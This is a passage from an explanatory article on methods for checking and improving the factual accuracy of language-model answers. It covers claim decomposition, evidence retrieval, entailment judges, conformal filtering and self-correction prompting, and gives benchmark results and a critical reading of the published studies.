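| Photo 51 is an X-ray image of DNA. | It shows the X-ray diffraction pattern of DNA fibres | Supported |
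| Raymond Gosling took Photo 51 in 1952. | He took it in May 1952 | Supported |
| Rosalind Franklin won the Nobel Prize for Photo 51 in 1962. | Crick, Watson and Wilkins shared the prize | Contradicted |

SAFE, a method from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), rewrites each claim to stand alone before searching for evidence. For example, "She won the Nobel Prize for it ten years later" doesn't name the person or give a date, so searching for it as written would turn up little useful evidence.

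*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements for splitting a sentence into claims. Each claim must follow from the original sentence, be checkable, make sense on its own and be a size the judge can handle. Together, the claims must cover everything checkable in the sentence.

A model can easily split a draft too finely. If it also extracted "Photo 51 is an image" and three similarly trivial claims from the Franklin draft, the share of supported claims would rise from five in six (83%) to nine in ten, but the draft would be no more accurate. Each extra claim also adds another chance of a false alarm.

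Splitting an answer into claims can also lose the connection between two facts. "Franklin missed the prize because she had died in 1958" might become "Franklin missed the prize" and "Franklin died in 1958". Both claims are true, but checking them separately doesn't check whether her death was the reason she missed the prize. To prevent this, Magomere and colleagues have the model identify causes, negations, attributions and similar relations before it writes the claims.

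They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to split text in this way and compared it with other methods on six test settings, using macro-F1. F1 combines the precision of a verdict with its recall (the share of relevant cases it finds), and macro-F1 averages F1 over the possible verdicts. With FActScore's prompt, the same Llama model without this training produced an average of 22.9 claims per input and scored 65.5%. The trained model produced 8.1 claims and scored 71.8%, and more than half of that improvement came from the new prompt alone. DyDecomp, which splits text much less, produced 1.7 claims per input and scored 65.9%, even though a much larger model did the splitting.

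Checking claim by claim still did little better than guessing on long responses from Microsoft Copilot. FActScore's prompt produced about 73 claims per response, and the resulting verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 50.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of right items and the share of wrong items that a checker classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. VeriScore, which extracts only checkable claims, produced 28 per response and reached 52.2%.

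### Finding evidence for each claim

Wikipedia covers the lives of well-known people, but not most of what users ask about. SAFE extended the check to the open web. For each claim, a language model writes a Google query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query, for five rounds. It then decides whether the results support the claim. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE's verdicts matched those of crowdworkers 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

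SAFE reads only the snippets on the search results page. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that a snippet can omit the passage that supports a true claim, or contain an ambiguous phrase that seems to confirm a false one. A search on a claim from the Franklin draft might return a snippet that mentions Photo 51 and the 1962 Nobel Prize in one sentence, while the winners' names appear further down the page.

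The researchers' own checker opens the sources. After each search, a model decides whether the evidence is enough or whether to search again, up to five times. The checker then downloads web pages and PDF files and gives a judge the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. For comparison with the automatic verdicts, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The table shows how often each checker agreed with the students' consensus.

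| Checker | Does the cited source exist as described? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Full-text checker | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

The full-text checker led SAFE by about seven claims in judging support, so the ranking is tentative. All three automatic checkers were clearly better at establishing that a source exists than at judging what it supports. The full-text checker cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search.

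Each claim in an answer needs the passage that bears on it, so good evidence for the answer as a whole is not enough. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 complex rumours from Twitter that they split into 1,169 parts. Human annotators judged every part and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the verdict. The researchers then excluded the unresolved rumours and asked the open model Qwen3-14B whether each remaining rumour was true as a whole, varying the input they gave it.

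| Input to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Parts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts with the model's verdicts, all the evidence repeated | 0.434 |
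| Parts with the model's verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |

The best result required both matching evidence and correct verdicts on the parts, and a working system does not have the correct verdicts. Matching evidence alone did slightly worse than no splitting at all. In the last two rows, which are closer to real use, accuracy dropped sharply when all the evidence was repeated and stayed about the same when the evidence was matched to the parts. These results come from a smaller test set and varied more between runs, so 0.596 is not clearly better than 0.564.

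Two other collections have no evidence matched by hand, so Akhter and colleagues could only repeat the same evidence for each part of a claim. Splitting claims lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on the collection that covers many fields, and made no significant difference on the one about COVID-19.

Wrong verdicts on the parts harmed the final verdict most when they were confident. Qwen3-14B identified 31% of the false parts, and only 28% of the parts it labeled false were actually false. A smaller trained network labeled far more parts "unverified", which did less harm to the final verdict when each part had its own evidence, but it identified only 4% of the false parts.

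### Judging support

FActScore and SAFE prompt a large language model for every verdict, which becomes expensive for an answer with dozens of claims. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) replaced the large model with a small one trained only to check claims against sources. GPT-4 helped generate the training examples, which include claims that need several sentences of evidence. The 770-million-parameter model roughly matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost. Magomere and colleagues used a later, 7-billion-parameter version to judge claims during training.

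Small models can also run the whole pipeline. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) used a 4-billion-parameter model to plan searches, summarize the results, search again where necessary and give a verdict. The model was right on 76.4% of the real-world claims in a test set called AVeriTeC, more than earlier systems built on much larger models.

HallDetect, a system from August 2026, shows how a judge's design affects the balance between missed errors and false alarms. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, built it to check whether a text is faithful to a given source, using hardware that a private person could own. A compressed language model extracts the claims. The program divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which makes 31 overlapping passages of different lengths. An entailment model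 with 435 million parameters then estimates, for each claim $c$ and passage $k$, the probability that the passage implies the claim and the probability that it contradicts it. The score is

$$\text{Score}(c)=\max_k P(\text{entails}\mid k,c)-\max_k P(\text{contradicts}\mid k,c)$$

For the Nobel claim, suppose the most favourable passage gives a 30% chance of support and the least favourable one an 85% chance of contradiction. The score is −0.55. A score of zero or less for any claim is enough to flag the whole text. If all $n$ scores are positive, the system computes

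$$1-\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\text{Score}(c_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

and flags the text if the result is above 0.5.

With Google's Gemma 2 extracting the claims, HallDetect caught 96% of the unfaithful summaries of news articles, but 36% of its flags were false alarms. When the same entailment model judged each summary whole, it caught only 52%, but only 17% of its flags were false alarms. On summaries of dialogues, more than three quarters of HallDetect's flags were wrong, whichever model extracted the claims. Oukelmoun and colleagues accept false alarms in order to miss few errors. They did not test the effect of splitting summaries into claims separately from the effect of the 31 passages, and they say the most important next experiment is a comparison with MiniCheck.

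Lost references were a common cause of false alarms. If a passage begins "She died in 1958", the entailment model can't tell who died. HallDetect also copies claims word for word instead of rewriting them. This prevents the extracting model from correcting an error that the checker should find, but it leaves unclear pronouns in the claims too. Rewriting the claims makes the pronouns clear but may change what the answer claimed.

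The formula can also miss unsupported additions in longer texts. A claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts gets a score near zero, possibly slightly positive. If one claim scores 0.05 and two others score 0.95, the result is 0.64 and the system flags the text. With nine others at 0.95 instead of two, the result falls to 0.29 and the text passes.

### Deleting, editing or flagging

The first section calculated that twenty claims, each 95% likely to be true, are all true only 36% of the time. Now suppose a checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. If the system deletes every flagged claim, a false claim remains with a probability of 5% × 20%, or 1%, for each of the twenty. The chance that no false claim remains is

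$$0.99^{20}\approx 82\%$$

Still, 54% of the flags are false alarms. An average answer has 19 true claims and one false claim. The checker flags an average of 0.95 of the true claims and catches the false one 80% of the time, which makes 1.75 flags per answer. Removing the flagged claims therefore loses about one true claim per answer, a modest loss for raising the share of answers with no false claims from 36% to 82%.

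The same checker would be far less useful if any flag led the system to withhold the whole answer. An answer with twenty true claims has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The system would deliver only 16% of all answers, and 80% of those would be free of error, slightly fewer than after deletion. (All of these figures assume that errors are independent.)

Deleting a claim is simple, but it can damage the surrounding text. If a false alarm removes the sentence about Photo 51 from the Franklin draft, "it" in the next sentence no longer refers to anything. Deleting a false claim also leaves the reader without the correct information, even when the checker has found it.

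*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) edits the text instead. It has a language model write questions that cover the draft, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA?", and searches the web for each. (Chain-of-Verification, a prompting method, has the model answer such questions itself.) A second prompt has the model judge whether the evidence disagrees with the draft. If it does, a third prompt has the model rewrite the draft to match the evidence, changing as little as possible. The Franklin draft might then end "Crick, Watson and Wilkins won the Nobel Prize ten years later."

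Besides the share of the text that sources support, RARR also measures how much of the original the edit preserves, since a system could achieve full support by replacing the draft with a sentence copied from Wikipedia. Unlike deletion, editing generates new text, which can contain a new mistake. If the search found the wrong passage, the edit can also turn a true claim into a false one.

Flagging claims leaves the draft unchanged and lets the reader decide what to do about them. It suits a lawyer who will read the sources anyway. But most of the claims that the checker above flags are true, so a reader who follows up every flag may eventually stop checking them.

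### Setting the threshold with conformal filtering

Many checkers score each claim, and deleting the low-scoring ones requires a cutoff. Conformal filtering uses labelled examples to set the cutoff so that, after the deletions, a chosen share of answers, such as 90%, should contain no unsupported claims.

The developer collects $n$ answers and has every claim in them labelled as supported or not. For each answer $i$, $S_i$ is the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim, or zero if it has none. Deleting everything up to $S_i$ would leave that answer clean. With $\alpha$ for the permitted failure rate, the threshold is the value at position

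$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

when the $S_i$ stand in order from lowest to highest. The brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new answer comes from the same mix as the labelled ones, its own highest unsupported score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions among them. It is therefore at or below the threshold with a probability of at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

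Suppose nine labelled answers have values of 0, 0, 0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45 and 0.70. For a target of 80%, $k$ is 8 and the threshold is 0.45. For 90%, $k$ is 9 and the threshold is 0.70. For 95%, $k$ would be 10, but there are only nine values, so the system could guarantee the target only by deleting every claim.

Suppose the claims in the Franklin draft have these scores: born in London 0.78, born in 1920 0.74, X-ray image 0.66, Nobel Prize 0.62, taken in 1952 0.58 and Gosling's studies 0.41. The 80% target deletes only the claim about Gosling's studies, which is true, and keeps the false claim about the prize. The 90% target deletes the false claim, along with everything else except Franklin's place and year of birth.

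In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied the method to systems that search several times before answering. They used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini on three sets of 60 questions each. Before filtering, 56% to 76% of the answers contained only supported claims. After filtering with a target of 95%, 96% to 97% did. The guarantee held on average, but the amount lost to filtering varied widely, as the results for GPT-4o mini show.

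| Questions | Target | Claims kept | Answers with any text left | Share of those with only supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 80% | 81% | 93% | 81% |
| Trivia | 90% | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| Trivia | 95% | 31% | 48% | 95% |
| Real Google searches | 80% | 45% | 65% | 70% |
| Real Google searches | 90% | 20% | 32% | 74% |
| Real Google searches | 95% | 4% | 10% | 72% |

If the system deletes all the text of an answer, that answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims. On the Google searches, the system met its 95% target by deleting nine in ten answers completely. More than a quarter of the answers that reached the user still contained an unsupported claim. Raising the target from 80% to 95% also lowered the share of remaining claims that were supported, from 87% to 82%.

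The scores explain some of this. Rehman and Yeh multiplied the similarity between the question and a retrieved passage by the similarity between the claim and that passage. Similarity depends heavily on subject matter, so "Franklin won the Nobel Prize" closely resembles a passage about why she did not. The number of examples also matters. Each threshold came from 30 labelled answers, and with a target of 95% the formula gives position 30, so the worst claim in those answers set the threshold.

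The guarantee also depends on two assumptions that are hard to meet in practice. New questions must resemble the labelled ones, so a threshold set on trivia has no guarantee for medical questions. The labels must also be correct. In these experiments, the model that wrote the answers also labelled the claims, though it could see the reference answer while labelling. Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee is an average over all questions, so failures may be concentrated in one subject.

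### Results on hard questions and in real products

Search has almost solved short factual questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong. Their HalluHard benchmark asks for long answers with a citation for every factual claim. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Another model then asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers.

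The benchmark counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains an invented package, import or function call. To limit the cost, the researchers tested 100 opening questions in each of the other three fields and checked up to five claims per answer. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

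| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Web search halved Opus's average rate, but it made little difference to GPT-5.2 on law and didn't help Opus with programming. Within each family, newer and larger models did better, with the average falling from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Opus and GPT-5.2 have since had stronger successors, so today's rates are probably lower.

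Search reduced wrong references proportionally more than unsupported content. On the research questions, the share of Opus's claims with a wrong reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content lacked support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. With search, at least 45% of GPT-5.2's claims therefore cited a real source that did not support them. A user who checks only that the cited paper exists would miss all of these errors.

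Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to file formats. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so the models wrote about details they had not read. Claude also cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers, which may explain why Claude's claims were supported more often.

The rates measure whether sources support the claims, and some unsupported claims may still be true. An automatic judge produced the rates, and about 12% of its verdicts about content differed from those of the two students. Errors of that size matter for a measured rate of 30% but cannot account for a rate of 84%.

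Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared later in the conversation, and hallucination rates rose with each turn in the three fields with citations. Checking the first answer can therefore prevent some later errors, if the system removes the false claim before the model reads it again.

Commercial products that search a curated collection have similar problems. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve cases and statutes before they answer. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI, the best of them, answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. The tests date from 2024, and the companies have changed their products since. HalluHard took 200 of its legal questions from this study.

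Professional fact-checkers, unlike lawyers, may have almost no sources to work with when a claim is new. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, which searches the web for news about a claim and has a language model judge whether the articles support it. Developers can set the share of the evidence that must support a claim before the system accepts it. On existing test sets, using only relevant articles from mainstream news raised macro-F1 by 19.1%, and a simple majority vote among the articles often did worse than a threshold chosen for the task.

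Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims less than 24 hours old. When RealTiCheck required support from 75% of the evidence, the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of the claims it accepted. Lowering the threshold to 25% balanced precision and recall better, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims. F1 rose to 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, so some of the system's apparent errors were on claims the fact-checkers disagreed about.

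## Prompting a model to criticise and revise its draft

A system can show the model its own draft, ask what is wrong with it, and then ask for a better version, all without searching for evidence. This needs no training, and similar prompts work for essays, programs and arithmetic problems. Three methods from 2023 made the idea popular, and they differ mainly in where the criticism comes from.

### Three methods from 2023

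In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model does all the work in response to three prompts:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The model reads the draft and writes feedback on it.
3. The model reads the draft and the feedback and writes a new version.
4. The system returns to step 2 with the new version, until it meets a stopping condition.

The model criticises and revises its draft until it meets a stopping condition, which can be a fixed number of rounds or a sign that the output has stopped improving, according to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). All the feedback comes from the model itself. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, the model points out that its draft reply gives no information about the game, and it then writes a more engaging reply. On CommonGen-Hard, where the model has to write text that includes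 a set of required words, the score rose from 44 to 67. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a critical study by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), reports that original result and also reran the test.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) is meant for agents, which are models that act in several steps and can try a task again:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt, for example by whether the agent reached its goal.
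3. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The system stores the note, and the model starts again with its stored notes in the prompt.
5. The loop stops when an attempt succeeds or the permitted attempts run out.

The memory is short, and the version in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) holds at most three notes, dropping the oldest first. Reflexion's score comes from outside the model, and the model only turns it into advice. Shinn and colleagues reported gains of 22 percentage points on simulated household tasks over 12 rounds, 20% on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), and up to 11% on Python programming.

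Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced open-ended criticism with specific questions:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The model reads the draft and writes questions that would test its facts.
3. The model answers those questions from its own knowledge.
4. The model rewrites the draft in the light of the answers.

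Each step runs once, so the method needs no stopping rule. When asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. The question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" produced the answer Chicago, and the same question about Bloomberg produced Boston. The revised list omitted both.

The main tests used Meta's Llama 65B. The table shows averages for 56 questions of this type.

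| Method | Right names per answer | Wrong names per answer | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Questions and answers in one prompt | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Answers in a separate prompt | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| One prompt per question | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

When the model answered its verification questions in a separate prompt, the method removed 77% of the wrong names and 36% of the right ones. On these questions, it deleted far more names than it added. On 418 factual questions with several short answers each, it also found more of the right answers. When each verification question had its own prompt, recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46 and precision from 0.40 to 0.50.

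### Why Chain-of-Verification hides the draft

A model bases its next words on the text already in its context. If a draft wrongly says that Hillary Clinton was born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. In the simplest version of Chain-of-Verification, one prompt produces both the questions and the answers, with the draft still in the context. Dhuliawala and colleagues observed that models tend to repeat false statements in their context, so the check may only repeat the mistake.

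They therefore put the questions into a new prompt without the draft. Another version gives each question its own prompt so that one answer can't influence the next. This takes more calls, but they can run at the same time. The results in the table fit the explanation, since both versions that hide the draft did better than the one that shows it. With only 56 questions, the difference between those two versions means little.

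The separation helps only if the model answers short questions more accurately than it states the same facts in a long answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that their model usually did. But the draft and the check can still share an error, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may therefore confirm wrong answers, particularly in specialised fields such as engineering.

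The comparison between draft and answers can also go wrong. One version adds a prompt to look for contradictions. In the paper's example, the draft mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845, and the answer to a check question about when Texas seceded from Mexico is 1836. The paper treats this as an inconsistency, but both dates are right because they belong to different events, so a model that followed the example would wrongly change a true sentence.

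### Gains that depended on the answer key

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct an answer did not give the right one in the first place. They noticed that some of the best results for self-correction, including Reflexion's on HotpotQA, came from systems that used the answer key to stop revising once an answer was right, so the model revised only answers already known to be wrong.

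They repeated the experiments with and without the answer key. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in the prompt, for up to two rounds. Without the key, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Own judgement, round 1 | Own judgement, round 2 |
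|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

With the answer key, revision cannot lower accuracy, because the share $v$ of right answers that it spoils is zero and only the gain $(1-p)u$ remains in the first section's formula. Even blind guessing then looks like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so after a wrong first choice, two different guesses among the other four will find the right answer half of the time. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

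When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers without the answer key, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by half. The wrong options in this test often look relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards one of them. On the math word problems, it kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a mistake.

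The researchers also tried three wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none of them raised accuracy. After two rounds with the mildest wording ("Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation"), GPT-4 Turbo got one fewer answer right in 200 on each test, which could easily be chance. Llama 2 lost at least four points with every wording. For GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger model, the result is better evidence that revision didn't help than that it did harm.

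Revision also takes extra computation, which could be used in other ways. Huang and colleagues tested debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds produced nine responses per word problem and scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

Another objection is that revision may make up for a poor first prompt. On CommonGen-Hard, Self-Refine's feedback prompt explained the task better than its draft prompt did. When Huang and colleagues reran the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, using seven calls. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 with one call, and revision lowered that to 75.1.

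### Conditions for a fair test

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned such objections into rules for the field. Their survey separates three questions that earlier papers had often confused and that each need a different experiment.

| Question | First answer | Information for the revision | Compare the result with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model improve its answer by its own judgement? | The best the model can give | Nothing new | The first answer |
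| Can it improve its answer with outside information? | The best it can give with the same resources | Tools, documents or extra training | The first answer |
| Is the final answer better than other methods produce? | Any | Any realistic source | Strong alternatives at similar cost |

No experiment may use the answer key, since a system that had the key would not need the model. The rule about the best first answer is harder to satisfy. RARR, the editing method from the previous section, searches the web to correct a draft that the model wrote without searching, though the same search could have informed the draft. This design can still show that the final text is good, but it can't show that correcting a draft is better than using the search to write it. A code interpreter avoids this problem because it has nothing to run until the model has written a program. CRITIC and similar loops use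 such tools.

Many well-known results break these rules. Reflexion's evaluator for HotpotQA compares each answer with the answer key. For some tasks, Self-Refine used wrongly labelled examples in the first-draft prompt and correctly labelled ones in the revision prompts. Studies of harmful output often asked for a harmless answer only at the revision stage, so the improvement may come just from that request.

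Setting such studies aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work in which a model improved good first answers on general tasks by prompting itself for feedback. They attribute this to the quality of the feedback, because models revise well when a reliable source identifies their errors but are poor at finding those errors themselves. The survey therefore recommends that papers report how often the feedback is correct, as well as the accuracy of the final answers.

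Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for tasks where checking is clearly easier than answering. Their examples include listing politicians, where the model can check one name at a time, and the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24 and simple arithmetic confirms the result. They also include writing a sentence with required words. But Huang and colleagues tested a task of that type, CommonGen-Hard, and found that revision lowered the score once the first prompt was good. This suggests that easy checking isn't enough for revision to help, though it may be necessary.

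### Revision on tasks that are easy to check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested revision on six benchmarks, chosen because it had a good chance of helping on them. The benchmarks were logical satisfiability (SAT), a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning problem called BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. The results have one column each for Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and "Gemini Pro". The last column combines Gemini 3 Pro Preview on some tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro on others, because Google retired the preview during the study.

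A SAT problem lists conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the solver must set the variables so that every condition holds. The paper's sample problem has 19 variables and 40 conditions. There are 524,288 ways to set the variables, but checking one takes only 40 short steps. The revision prompt included an instruction to go through the conditions one by one.

Mistral Large improved from 34.6% to 65.0% on 234 such problems. It solved 81 at first. Revision corrected 76 of its 153 wrong answers and spoiled 5 of its 81 right ones, which gives

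$$81+76-5=152$$

or 65.0%. The other models improved too, and revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. None of them lost more than one right answer on this test.

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how different the outcome can be on another task. On 400 multiple-choice questions from BBEH it was right 140 times at first, or 35%. Revision made 51 wrong answers right, a gain of 12.75 percentage points, and 53 right answers wrong, a loss of 13.25:

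$$140+51-53=138$$

Revision lowered accuracy by half a point, to 34.5%, but it changed whether the answer was right on 104 questions, more than a quarter of the test. The model corrected 20% of its wrong answers and made 38% of its right answers wrong. At these rates, revision leaves accuracy unchanged for a model that starts at about 34% and lowers it for any model that starts higher.

Across the 23 kinds of BBEH problem, gains tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 means identical order. Gains also tended to be larger on problems that need more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.54. Scores rose by an average of 16 percentage points on logic-grid puzzles and fell by 4 on film recommendations. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated the problems for verifiability and reasoning, so these correlations depend on their judgement.

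Stav and colleagues say they checked that the revision prompts added no information about the task, but the BBEH prompts still don't meet one of Kamoi's conditions. The first prompt calls only for an answer in a fixed form, while the revision prompt lets the model think step by step. Part of the gain on BBEH may therefore come from the chance to reason. Both HLE prompts included an instruction to reason step by step, and accuracy still rose for every model, significantly for DeepSeek (from 13.5% to 20.0%) and Flash Lite (from 16.5% to 23.5%).

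The study has no baseline that spends the same computation on extra samples. For SAT, one can at least calculate a limit. If Mistral drew two ordinary answers with its first-try accuracy of 34.6%, and a perfect checker picked the better one, it would succeed at most

$$1-(1-0.346)^2\approx 57\%$$

of the time. Revision reached 65%, so on this task the second look achieved more than a second draw could have. The comparison flatters revision a little, because a check of 40 conditions takes more text than a plain answer. For Haiku, DeepSeek and Flash Lite, the same limit lies slightly above what revision achieved, so extra samples with a reliable checker might have done just as well. A short program can serve as that checker for SAT.

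Gains were smaller for the strongest models. Gemini Pro's score rose from 84.0% to 85.1% on BBEH multiple choice and from 97% to 100% on SAT, where it had little room to improve. The hidden reasoning of these models may already catch the mistakes that a separate revision would find.

### A comparison of methods

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven correction methods on a benchmark called CorrectBench. The table shows some of the results, as average percent accuracy across several models. Each test has about 100 questions. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH contains competition problems.

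| Method | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 18.6 | 86.5 | 75.1 | 80.8 |
| "Think step by step" | 16.5 | 92.0 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Self-Refine | 40.7 | 91.7 | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 37.4 | 92.2 | 79.3 | 83.0 |
| Reflexion without tools | 19.3 | 67.6 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| Reflexion with tools | 26.9 | 89.9 | 81.4 | 88.0 |

Tie and colleagues conclude that models can correct themselves, especially on complex tasks, but the jump they report on GPQA may be weak evidence for this. The plain prompt scored 18.6%, while guessing would score 25% because GPQA normally offers four options. A score below chance suggests a fault in the first step, perhaps in the prompt or in how the researchers extracted the answers. A second pass could gain many points just by repairing that fault. Kamoi and colleagues warn about this kind of weak starting point.

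On GSM8K, asking the model to think step by step improved accuracy as much as Self-Refine or Chain-of-Verification did, with a fraction of the compute. Self-Refine's gain on MATH is more convincing, because it added almost seven points there while step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy. But the results don't include a comparison with voting over an equal number of sampled answers.

Reflexion's two rows show that its effect depends heavily on the source of feedback. It lowered accuracy on word problems by 19 points without tools and raised it by 3 points with them. Tie and colleagues suggest that weaker models get stuck on a wrong answer without outside correction. For DeepSeek-V3, which they count among the reasoning models, the added methods made little difference on most tests.

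### Detecting, locating and correcting

A revision can fail because the model doesn't notice the error, looks for it in the wrong place, or finds it but doesn't know the right answer. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) separately measured how well three older models detected, located and corrected errors on 500 harder problems from GSM8K. The last column of the table, calculated from Li's counts, gives the share of right answers that revision would have to make wrong to cancel out its corrections.

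| Model | First-try accuracy | Errors noticed | Errors corrected | Break-even loss of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 of 168 (27%) | 13.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 of 148 (29%) | 12.2% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many errors as it detected. The detection and correction tests used different prompts, and the correction prompt was an instruction to check the steps and fix any errors. The model worked through the problem again to do this, and a new attempt can succeed even if the model would have labelled the old one correct.

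The detection figures are hard to interpret without the share of right answers that a model wrongly rejects. Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that calls every solution incorrect would score 100%. GPT-3.5's 82% may reflect an ability to spot errors or a tendency to call answers wrong. For the same reason, the correction figures don't show how many right answers revision would make wrong. DeepSeek-Chat could change only 5 of its 470 right answers to wrong ones before revision stopped improving its accuracy.

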